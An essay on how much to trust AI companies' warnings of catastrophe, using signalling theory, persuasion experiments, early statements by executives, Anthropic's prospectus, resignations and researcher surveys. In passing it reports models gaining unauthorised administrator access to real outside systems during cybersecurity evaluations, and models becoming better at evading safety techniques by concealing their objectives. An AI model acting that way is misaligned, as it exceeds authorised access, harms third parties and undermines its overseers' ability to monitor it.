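There is no room for a third word. For the speaker to stay honest, each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here, so three categories would need a total width of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. If the bias were 0.05, three would fit. As the bias grows, "low" covers a smaller range, and at a bias of 0.25 it disappears. The speaker then calls everything high, and the listener should ignore her and answer 0.5. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, the speaker's messages are more informative when she and the listener want more similar things.

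With a bias of 0.1, "high" covers 70% of the range and "low" covers the other 30%. So when a company is known to lean towards alarm, people learn less when it calls a danger high than when it calls one low. If it announces a 72% chance of disaster, they should respond no more strongly than if it had just said "high". For the same reason, Sally's employer in the first section's example could learn from her rough statements but not from her precise ones.

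As Cain notes in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Crawford and Sobel did not cover a listener who doesn't know about the speaker's bias. Such a listener would believe the speaker's inflated figures and respond about 0.1 too strongly nearly every time. That is a smaller error than the average of about 0.15 for a listener who knows about the bias and has only "low" and "high" to go on. But the informed listener's errors fall on both sides of the truth, while the trusting listener's all favor the speaker. The trusting listener also won't notice if the speaker starts adding 0.3 instead of 0.1.

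A statement that the listener can check is not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it. A company comes closer to being unable to lie when it lets outsiders repeat its tests. If it profits from alarm and describes a frightening test without letting anyone see it, a listener may reasonably wonder whether the full results are less frightening. But the company may have a good reason for secrecy, such as keeping instructions for an attack from people who might use them.

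### When holding back a product is informative

A listener can learn more from what someone does than from what they say, if a bluffer would lose too much by doing the same. Spence made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), and it applies to products too.

Suppose a company withholds a product, saying it is too dangerous to sell, and being believed is worth 50 to the company in reputation or influence. Withholding a safe product would cost it 80 in lost profit. Withholding a dangerous one would cost only 30, because accidents and lawsuits would have eaten up much of the profit anyway. The company would therefore gain 20 by withholding a dangerous product but lose 30 by withholding a safe one, so a listener can infer that a withheld product is dangerous.

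Now suppose being believed is worth 100. Withholding brings the maker of the dangerous product a gain of 70 and the maker of the safe one a gain of 20. Both withhold, and the act tells the listener nothing. (This can't last once people catch on, because they will stop believing companies that withhold products, and the reward will shrink.)

With these costs, withholding separates the two makers as long as being believed is worth more than 30 and less than 80. The difference between the costs matters more than their size. If withholding cost 200 whether or not the product was dangerous, it would show only that the company badly wanted to be believed. A sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks, since a company whose product isn't ready gives up very little by not selling it. Resignations and delayed releases therefore have to be judged case by case.

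The company may also misjudge its product. Suppose its tests detect 80% of real dangers and wrongly flag 10% of safe products. If it withholds a product only when the tests flag it, a listener who thought the product had a 10% chance of being dangerous should raise that to 47%, the same as after a warning from the disinterested expert. A costly signal can remove doubt about the company's honesty, but not about the accuracy of its tests.

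### Advice against the adviser's interest

Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision maker should sometimes prefer sources that lean one way, even if they are no easier to consult, although people usually assume that a neutral adviser is best. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy and explained that when a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser couldn't have told him.

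In the earlier example, suppose the warning comes instead from a company that loses money whenever the public worries about its product. It warns with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it isn't, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of 30. That warning should raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 77%, while the disinterested expert's warning would raise it only to 47%. If he takes precautions only when danger is more likely than not, only the company's warning would change his decision. The company's silence should lower his estimate only to 7%, because it keeps quiet about 70% of real dangers.

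How much a warning should change your mind depends on whether the speaker gains more from alarm or from reassurance. A company's warning may have a ratio of 1.5 if it benefits from alarm, but 30 if it benefits from reassurance. AI companies have had reasons both to alarm and to reassure, so a listener has to judge which were stronger when the company spoke. Critics who discount a company's warnings because alarm is profitable should also give extra weight to its reassurances.

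The builder of a technology usually knows more about it than outsiders do and also has more at stake. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who faces a similar choice between an adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. The leader can also consult both. If the better-informed adviser becomes somewhat more biased, the leader may do best to dismiss the loyal adviser, because the better-informed one will then be more truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should dismiss the better-informed adviser instead. In this model, a moderate bias is not a good enough reason to stop listening to an expert.

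### How people treat biased speakers

People are more likely to believe speakers who argue against their own interest. The best-known demonstration is a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams. In it, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*.

In a 1978 study, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken looked more closely at the reasons. Wood (1978) describes the design in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. Changing quickly would put the company's finances at risk, but changing slowly might permanently ruin the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he had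 worked with industrial interests, and others that he had worked with environmental ones. In some versions he spoke to company workers, and in others to environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism.

The lawyer was less persuasive when his past or his audience gave participants reason to expect what he said. If he had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts, which the psychologists called a knowledge bias. If he was speaking to environmentalists, they thought he was telling the audience what it wanted to hear (a reporting bias). Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, similarly argue that people treat bias and dishonesty as separate faults.

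Critics of AI companies allege both kinds of bias. Those who call the warnings marketing allege a reporting bias. Gary Marcus, who accepts that insiders are afraid but thinks they are mistaken, describes something closer to a knowledge bias. Speakers who give up money to issue a warning are harder to accuse of a reporting bias, but however much they sacrifice, they may still have a knowledge bias if they have spent years among colleagues with the same fears.

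In a follow-up for her thesis, Wood had 288 students read a fictional student's views on freedom of speech and then his argument about whether to restrict pornography on campus. He always argued against the reader's own opinion. When his position on pornography was not the one his views on free speech would suggest, readers thought him less biased, more objective and more influenced by facts. They found him equally sincere either way. The effect on their opinions was weaker. Overall it only approached statistical significance, and the thesis reports opposite directions for it in the results and the discussion. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people judge a speaker than of whether he changes their minds.

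Wood also found that readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position surprised them. She suggests that they paid less attention to what he said once they had decided he was unbiased. An earlier study by Eagly and Chaiken, on topics that mattered more to the participants, had found the opposite. But if Wood is right, people may check a warning least carefully when they admire the person for giving it.

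People may not discount an interested speaker enough. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which speakers who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but were just as persuasive as speakers whose leanings the listeners didn't know.

### When the speaker admits the conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that telling listeners about a speaker's interest can make matters worse. They were testing the theory behind the rules that make doctors and stock analysts disclose their conflicts, which is that listeners do better when they know about the speaker's interest. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes two of their experiments in detail.

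In the first, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins and were paid for accuracy. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each contained between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. In one group, advisers earned more when their estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only one of those groups told estimators this, in large bold type directly under the suggestion.

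The second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. It was a harder test of the theory that disclosure backfires, because it gave estimators more help. They had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the adviser had to write out the disclosure by hand.

| Measure | Interests aligned | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
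|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Coins: estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: average advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $1,142 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Houses: estimator's average pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

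In both experiments, advisers exaggerated most when the estimator knew about their conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to compensate if they expect listeners to discount what they say, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports the same team's further studies of both explanations.

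The coin experiment has a flaw, which Cain acknowledges. The jars held $18.16 on average, but advisers with no reason to exaggerate guessed less, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth. Estimators who sensibly marked it down could end up further from the right answer. The house experiment avoided this problem. Disclosure made estimators discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice had gone up by about $19,000. Estimators who were told about the conflict earned over a third less than those who weren't.

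Later experiments by other researchers found more benefit from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) review three of them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advisers, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for instance, told advisers the true value to within a narrow range, so an adviser who went outside it was plainly lying. Cain is a party to the dispute, having run the original experiments, but the reply seems right for warnings about future technology. Nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe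 to within a narrow range, so nobody can prove that a company is exaggerating it, and the company itself may not realise that it is.

Nearly every article about AI companies' warnings mentions the companies' financial interests. If executives behave like the students in these experiments, which is far from certain, being suspected could encourage them to sound more alarming.

Listeners also have trouble ignoring a number once they have heard it. In an experiment by Cain and Don Moore, 112 students answered factual questions, such as what the population of the United States is, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a note saying that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Their answers still shifted toward the suggestions, and the notes made no significant difference. Anyone about to hear an insider's estimate of the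 chance of catastrophe would do well to write down their own first.

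## Test whether the motive explains the warning

The weight a company's warning deserves depends largely on how readily the company would warn about something harmless. Nobody can measure that directly, but if money explains a warning, the warning should appear when there is money to gain and fade when there isn't. A listener can therefore look for times when only one of the two was present. Did the speaker give the warning before having the motive? Does the speaker repeat it in private, or in documents where a false statement could bring a lawsuit? What did the speaker give up for it? Do people without the motive agree?

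Scott Alexander used some of these tests in October 2026 to argue that the AI companies' warnings are not a plot to raise their share prices. He writes that this debate, unlike many about AI, isn't hard to resolve, because all the stories about a plot are "clearly false". Much of his evidence is good, but some is weaker than he makes it sound.

### Before the companies existed

On October 27, 2013, five people met to argue about how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit concerned with the safety of future AI, should spend its time. One of them was Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford with no job in the technology industry. MIRI recorded the meeting and published an edited, partly paraphrased transcript (MIRI, 2014), so its wording may not be exact.

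Alexander cites this transcript to show that the heads of AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. It does show that Amodei took the subject seriously more than seven years before he helped found Anthropic. He talked about "potentially world-ending AIs" without embarrassment, and he treated it as agreed that predicting and constraining a general AI would be much harder than building a Mars rover.

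But Amodei was one of the sceptics in that room. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow, described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and then covers the universe in smiling faces. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He suggested that many machines capable of ending the world would first make a disabling mistake about how the world works, so that "we aren't threatened in the first place". According to the institute's summary, he also thought that it shouldn't be too hard to examine the inside of a question-answering AI, and that people rally fairly easily behind safety. He wasn't especially alarmed about other technologies either: he dismissed a worry about computers built by nanotechnology, and said that officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had worried more about synthetic biology than he thought justifiable.

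Amodei's warnings are different now. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. His alarm seems to have grown, but over the same years AI became far more capable and his own stake in it became enormous. The transcript rules out the crudest theory, that he invented the danger to sell a product. It doesn't show how much of his greater alarm comes from what he has learned since 2013 and how much from what he has stood to gain. He does have at least one visible reason to worry more. He once expected that people could inspect an AI without too much trouble, but in 2026 his company told investors that its models had got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

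Sam Altman's early statements are more dramatic. Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) describes superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. He published this in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. That June he told a conference that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, adds that he had recently invested in a company working on AI safety, and that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety if he were President Obama.

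On May 25, between the blog post and the conference, Altman sent Elon Musk an email that later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". So he already had a laboratory in mind when he made his remark in June, before OpenAI existed. The February post is better evidence because it predates the email, but only by three months, and he already made his living by backing technology companies.

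A sincere early warning doesn't rule out later exaggeration, because someone can believe in a danger for years and start exaggerating it once they benefit from doing so. Early statements are useful mainly as a baseline. If later warnings go further, the listener can ask what new evidence the speaker has seen since.

Fear of AI is also part of why some of these people started companies. OpenAI's founders said they wanted a safer competitor to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with how it handled safety. Their fear is therefore more likely to be sincere, but it is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. If people who fear AI are the ones who start AI companies, the heads of those companies will be afraid whether or not building the technology has taught them anything alarming. They may agree about the danger because they already feared AI when they chose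 the work.

The test also depends on which motive a critic suspects. A financial motive usually has a starting date, such as the founding of a company or a grant of shares, but the wish to be important in history, which von Neumann suspected in people who professed guilt, does not. An ambitious man of thirty might like to believe that a terrible technology is coming and that the world needs somebody like him to handle it. His early warnings can't rule out that motive, and it is hard to think of any record that could.

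### In private

If warnings are advertising, a company has little reason to repeat them where no customer or investor can hear. The emails from Musk's lawsuit are useful evidence because OpenAI's founders presumably didn't expect strangers to read them, and they contain real anxiety. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and Altman that the organisation's goal was to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of work). He objected to a proposed structure because it could have given Musk that kind of power.

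Both emails are evidence that the founders thought AI would be extremely powerful. They are weaker evidence for the public warnings about extinction, because much of the fear in them is that the wrong person will build it first. Altman was worried about Google, and Sutskever about Musk. That fear is compatible with great ambition. Altman told Musk that nobody could stop AI, and in the same email proposed start-up-style pay for the people who would build it.

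The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Page Hedley had proposed to OpenAI executives a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body something like NATO. Amodei had also said in a 2017 podcast that he hoped organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. Alexander describes him as the leader of a safety-focused faction that usually lost to Greg Brockman's business-focused one, and as so anxious that he kept insisting their work was too dangerous to release. A commercial motive does not easily explain why he would give such warnings to his own colleagues.

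However, a warning given in private can still be meant to influence the listener. Oppenheimer made his remark about blood privately, to a man he was there to lobby. Alexander himself describes constant office politics at OpenAI in those years, and saying "this is too dangerous" could help someone in an argument over who controls a release. Ulam suspected Edward Teller of pointing out dangers to gain influence, and most of Teller's listeners were officials, not customers.

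More recent evidence about private talk reaches the public indirectly. On October 9, 2026, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were "privately gaming out scenarios" for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. Herbst (2026) relays the story in *The Clause That Can't Fire* and describes the catastrophe as expected, not hypothetical. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

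If the report is accurate, the executives privately expect serious trouble, which counts against the theory that their warnings are insincere. But a cyberattack that shuts down the water supply is a much smaller disaster than human extinction. The executives were also preparing to brief members of Congress to influence whatever rules followed the first catastrophe. So they appear to have been both frightened of an accident and interested in shaping the rules, and the report gives no reason to think that either concern was a cover for the other.

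### In a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, which includes the prospectus for investors. Investors can sue if the filing misstates or omits something important. Anthropic's S-1 became public on October 26, 2026. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, valued at $1.5 trillion according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share price rose on the first day.

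Before the filing, The State of AI predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe the danger in respectable terms such as liability, reputational harm and exposure to regulation. They did some of this, for example by warning that a catastrophe might be too large for any insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry, to cover. But Anthropic also told investors outright that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. It warned that its models might act harmfully on a large scale without anyone intervening, and that it could lose track of what is happening in its own operations as the models write more of its code and do more of its research.

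A company that didn't believe its own warnings would probably have included the same sentence in its prospectus. Investors sue over risks that a company left out, but hardly anybody sues because a company listed a disaster that never came. By October, Amodei had given a probability for the end of the world, and Evan Hubinger had publicly agreed with a colleague who resigned over that risk. After that, leaving extinction out of the prospectus would have been reckless, even if every lawyer who worked on it thought the idea was silly.

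The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't mean much either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, needed 50,400, so a company can write a long risk section without fearing for humanity's survival. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that such a long document contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair criticism of the law, which requires companies to tell investors what might lose them money.

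Two other parts of the filing are more informative than the line about humanity, and the first is its account of particular events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read somebody's personal information. The company added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Outsiders could check these statements in court, and a false one would be expensive whether it overstated or understated the danger, so readers can give both the alarming and the reassuring statements more weight than anything in an executive's essay.

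The second is the tone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot", and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If frightening talk attracts investors, the company should have used it most in its prospectus. Instead, Anthropic seems to have been calmer with investors than with the public. In September, Amodei had warned in an essay that within six to twelve months AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet".

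Critics who think fear sells shares have to explain why Anthropic used less of it in its prospectus than Amodei did in his essays, and defenders have to explain why the public got the more alarming version. The likeliest explanation is that lawyers write prospectuses and Amodei writes his own essays, and neither is a neutral statement of what the company believes.

### What the warning cost

A sacrifice is evidence that someone believes their own warning if they wouldn't have made that sacrifice without believing it. Three people who left AI companies gave up different amounts.

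Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. He was 75 and had sold a company to Google ten years earlier. He gave up a comfortable position, but many people retire at that age, and leaving made him much more famous. His departure is therefore good evidence that he wanted to talk about the danger, but weaker evidence of how much he would have given up to do so.

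Daniel Kokotajlo's case is stronger. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a promise not to criticise it. He refused, although by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists wrote about it, so he seems to have kept the shares. That doesn't weaken the evidence, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

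Jacob Coxon, who was 28, left Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before its shares began trading. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars, though the amount would depend on how many of his shares had vested. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Some people suggested that Coxon's resignation was a stunt to prepare for the listing. The State of AI accepts that the company's incentives are tangled but argues that the theory fails on the details. American rules restrict what a company may say publicly when it is about to sell shares, so staging a resignation would have been an odd legal risk to take when another essay could have brought the same publicity.

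Giving up shares is a better signal than it first appears, because the sacrifice is smaller for a believer than for a bluffer. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everybody within a few years has less use for two million dollars than someone who expects to live a long time and spend it. Costly signals depend on this kind of difference. It is also a reason not to admire the believer's courage too much, since he thought he might not live to enjoy the money.

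All of this is evidence that the people giving the warnings believe them. Jones complains that Coxon offered almost no detail about how AI would wipe out humanity and no evidence that it would, and that journalists seldom asked. Giving up a fortune doesn't supply that detail or evidence. Television programs also interview researchers who leave because they are terrified, but usually ignore those who leave because they are bored or have decided that the danger is exaggerated. Alexander mentions "dozens" of people who left companies to warn about AI, but without knowing how many left unworried, a reader can't tell whether those dozens are a large or small share of the departures.

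Companies can make sacrifices too, such as slowing their own work. In September, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and found no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own work. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow down alone. As he read it, the company planned to have AI improve AI and expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't.

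Then, on November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, uses an enormous amount of computing power. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

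Six weeks is 42 days, so by that estimate about 94% of the delay disappears before it reaches the thing people are afraid of. That doesn't show the announcement was theatre, because the estimate measures only the benefit to the world. Whether the delay is evidence of sincerity depends on what Anthropic lost, and on whether a company that thought the danger imaginary would have accepted that loss. Six weeks matters in a market where, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had just struggled against OpenAI for a quarter. But its existing models continued to sell, and it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing. It also had a good deal to gain from being believed, after two months of people saying that it would never slow down. A cynical company might have accepted the same loss, so the delay is modest evidence of sincerity.

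Amodei's stated purpose wasn't to postpone anything by a set number of days, either. If six weeks of extra work made the next model more secure, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on schedule. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what the company did with the time. The forecasters have leanings too. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, and a six-week pause is unlikely to impress anyone who believes that.

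Anthropic has made larger sacrifices for other principles. It refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the fight could harm its reputation and drive away customers however it ended. This shows that the company will sometimes lose money over a principle. But the principle concerned what governments may do with AI, and a firm could hold it without believing that AI might kill everyone.

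### Do people without the motive agree?

Alexander's first piece of evidence is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it in "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

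This result is probably the best single reply to the theory that companies invented the danger, because a professor who owns no Anthropic shares gains nothing when they rise. But the question combined extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who expected people to survive under the permanent control of machines would count the same as one who expected everybody to die. The 72% is also a weaker finding than it looks, because researchers tend to say yes when asked whether the world needs more research.

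Wording matters a good deal in these surveys. Grace's team asked about extinction in several ways in their 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave it a chance of at least 10%, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. The respondents' combined forecast also gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Since their answers to two such closely related questions were 69 years apart, the respondents probably don't have a precise forecast of extinction either.

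Only about 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey did so. If none of the others had shared the fear, the true proportion would have been roughly 7%, not somewhere near half. Nothing suggests that the difference was so extreme, but people who care about the future of AI are surely more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The survey shows that serious worry is common among AI researchers, but not that most of them share it, let alone that the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

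A survey of researchers also removes only one motive. Academics don't share in Anthropic's profits, but they benefit if governments, universities and bright students think their subject is the most important in the world. Von Neumann's joke about claiming credit was also about physicists on salaries.

The credit-claiming motive applies most easily to the most famous people giving warnings. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, and journalists call them the godfathers of AI. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began campaigning about AI's dangers in 2023. Alexander writes that he "regretted his life's work", but Bengio used the word "lost" in a BBC interview that May. The stronger version makes a better story, as it did with Oppenheimer. Alexander also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was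 affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only because he had just left one.

Two of the three godfathers are alarmed, but LeCun says he isn't worried. Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. That is a reason for caution about LeCun's testimony, but a reader who discounts him for his company should apply the same discount to Amodei, whose company is worth about five hundred times as much. The two-to-one split among the godfathers doesn't settle the question.

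### How independent are the witnesses?

Many of the people Alexander lists know each other well, and the 2013 meeting shows how small their circle was. One of the five, Holden Karnofsky, helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. He later married Amodei's sister Daniela and went to work at Anthropic, where she is president. Another, the graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei and Paul Christiano in 2016. Christiano was also discussed at the meeting, because he was doing mathematical work with the institute. Alexander counts him among the people who left a company and still warned of the danger, but in 2017 he was half of Amodei's safety team.

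Alexander is also close to some of his witnesses. He wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, was based for years at the institute whose strategy Amodei and the others were debating. These ties are innocent, since people who worry about an unusual problem naturally find each other, read the same books and marry into each other's families. But because of them, the number of witnesses overstates the evidence, perhaps by a lot.

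Sometimes a warning explicitly relies on other people's warnings. In September 2026 Musk said that the danger from AI was very significant, and that when so many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". A listener who has already heard those people learns nothing more about AI from Musk. He also owned a competing AI business, so he had the same motive.

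The objection can go too far, because close acquaintance makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. LeCun worked under Hinton as a young researcher in Toronto and spent much of his career on the same problems as the other two, yet he came to the opposite conclusion. Amodei spent an afternoon in 2013 with people who were much more frightened than he was, and he argued with them. The problem also affects the survey less than Alexander's list of names, because most of the 1,580 researchers can't have belonged to one circle of friends in California, though the same news coverage may have influenced them.

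Alexander says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than former employees or people who never worked at one. His evidence, a survey of researchers and a list of prominent individuals, can't show this. A better test would put the same questions to random samples of all three groups and compare the answers. If company staff were no more worried than comparable academics, the financial motive could explain very little. If they were much more worried, critics would suspect that owning shares had influenced them, and the companies would reply that their staff had seen unreleased models.

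### Sincere, and still useful to the industry

Together, the tests make a conspiracy very unlikely, as Alexander argues. Too many people worried about AI before they could profit from it, warned colleagues who didn't want to hear it, or gave up money to warn more loudly. His third argument, that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", is also reasonable, though limited, since warnings invite bans and hostility as well as investment.

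But he is rebutting the claim that the companies are lying, and some of the best critics don't claim that. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but objects that their fear serves the industry anyway. Evidence about Amodei's views in 2013 can't answer this objection, because Seymour could accept the whole transcript and still make it. Sincere fear might even serve a company better than faked fear, since it is more convincing.

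A company can benefit from sincere fear without anyone planning it. If investors and recruits are drawn to founders who think AI will be extremely powerful and dangerous, those founders will get more money and staff than founders who think AI is an ordinary product. After a few years the industry's leaders will be honestly afraid, and all of them will pass a test of personal sincerity. Anthropic's history fits this account. Its founders worried about safety, and their company reached a value of $1.5 trillion in under six years.

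Seymour's argument fits the history of OpenAI less well. The faction worried about AI's dangers usually lost there, and Amodei, Christiano and Kokotajlo all left. If fear had been so valuable to the company, it would probably have promoted them. The argument probably describes some firms at some times, particularly young firms that need to justify their existence.

Even where he is right, his argument is about what the warnings do for the industry, not whether they are true. It still matters to a listener, because if the industry selects frightened people to lead it, their sincerity is weak evidence about the technology, and the listener needs to know what they have seen.

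### People who say there is nothing to fear

People who call the danger imaginary often sell AI or the chips it runs on, and they deserve the same questions. In June 2025, reporters in Paris asked Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, about Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate many office jobs. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of thinking AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people as superstition in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He also used Bruce Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to explain the people who were worried, but did not dwell on what an investor in AI start-ups stands to lose from regulation.

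It is hard to find out what AI developers who doubt the danger thought before they had a stake. Amodei and Altman left a record because frightened people talk about their fear, but people with no particular worries about superintelligence rarely write about it. LeCun had doubted the danger for years before he started his own company, but for most of that time he already had a stake, because he was in charge of AI research at Facebook, which he joined in 2013.

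Nvidia is a little less optimistic in its annual reports than in the speeches. It warns investors that problems with the responsible use of AI could harm its reputation and finances or expose it to liability. This warning deserves the same discount as Anthropic's line about humanity, because Nvidia's lawyers also have good reason to list too many risks. It does show that, for legal purposes, the company treats some harm from AI as a real possibility.

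The two sides differ more clearly in what they have sacrificed. Several people have given up jobs or risked shares to warn about AI. Huang and Andreessen have made no comparable sacrifice to reassure people, since a slower industry would buy fewer chips and earn investors less. The comparison isn't entirely fair to them, because someone who thinks AI is safe has no reason to resign from a company that makes it. A similar sacrifice on the reassuring side would have to come from someone whose living depends on the alarm. If the head of an AI safety charity announced that the danger was small and that donors should send their money elsewhere, that would be much stronger evidence than a speech by a chip maker.

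People without a product to sell share some of Huang's doubts. In Grace's 2024 survey, a large minority of researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 10%. Gary Marcus, who rejects the idea of extinction by 2030, has spent years criticising the companies Huang supplies, so his doubts are better evidence than Huang's. Marcus has an interest too, though a smaller one, because he has long said these companies overrate what they have built.

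## Check the warning itself: what came of earlier alarms and denials

A listener who knows why a company gave a warning still has to find out whether the danger is real. We can't look up the answer for a new technology, but we know it at least partly for some older ones, and those cases suggest how makers tend to go wrong.

To check a warning, someone first has to write down what harm the speaker expects, how large it will be and when. Dario Amodei's statement of September 2026, that within six to twelve months AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", includes a date but is vaguer about the harm. If no AI has taken over anything by September 2027, Amodei can fairly reply that he only said a model could. People who disagree about what taking over the internet would involve may also never agree on whether he was right.

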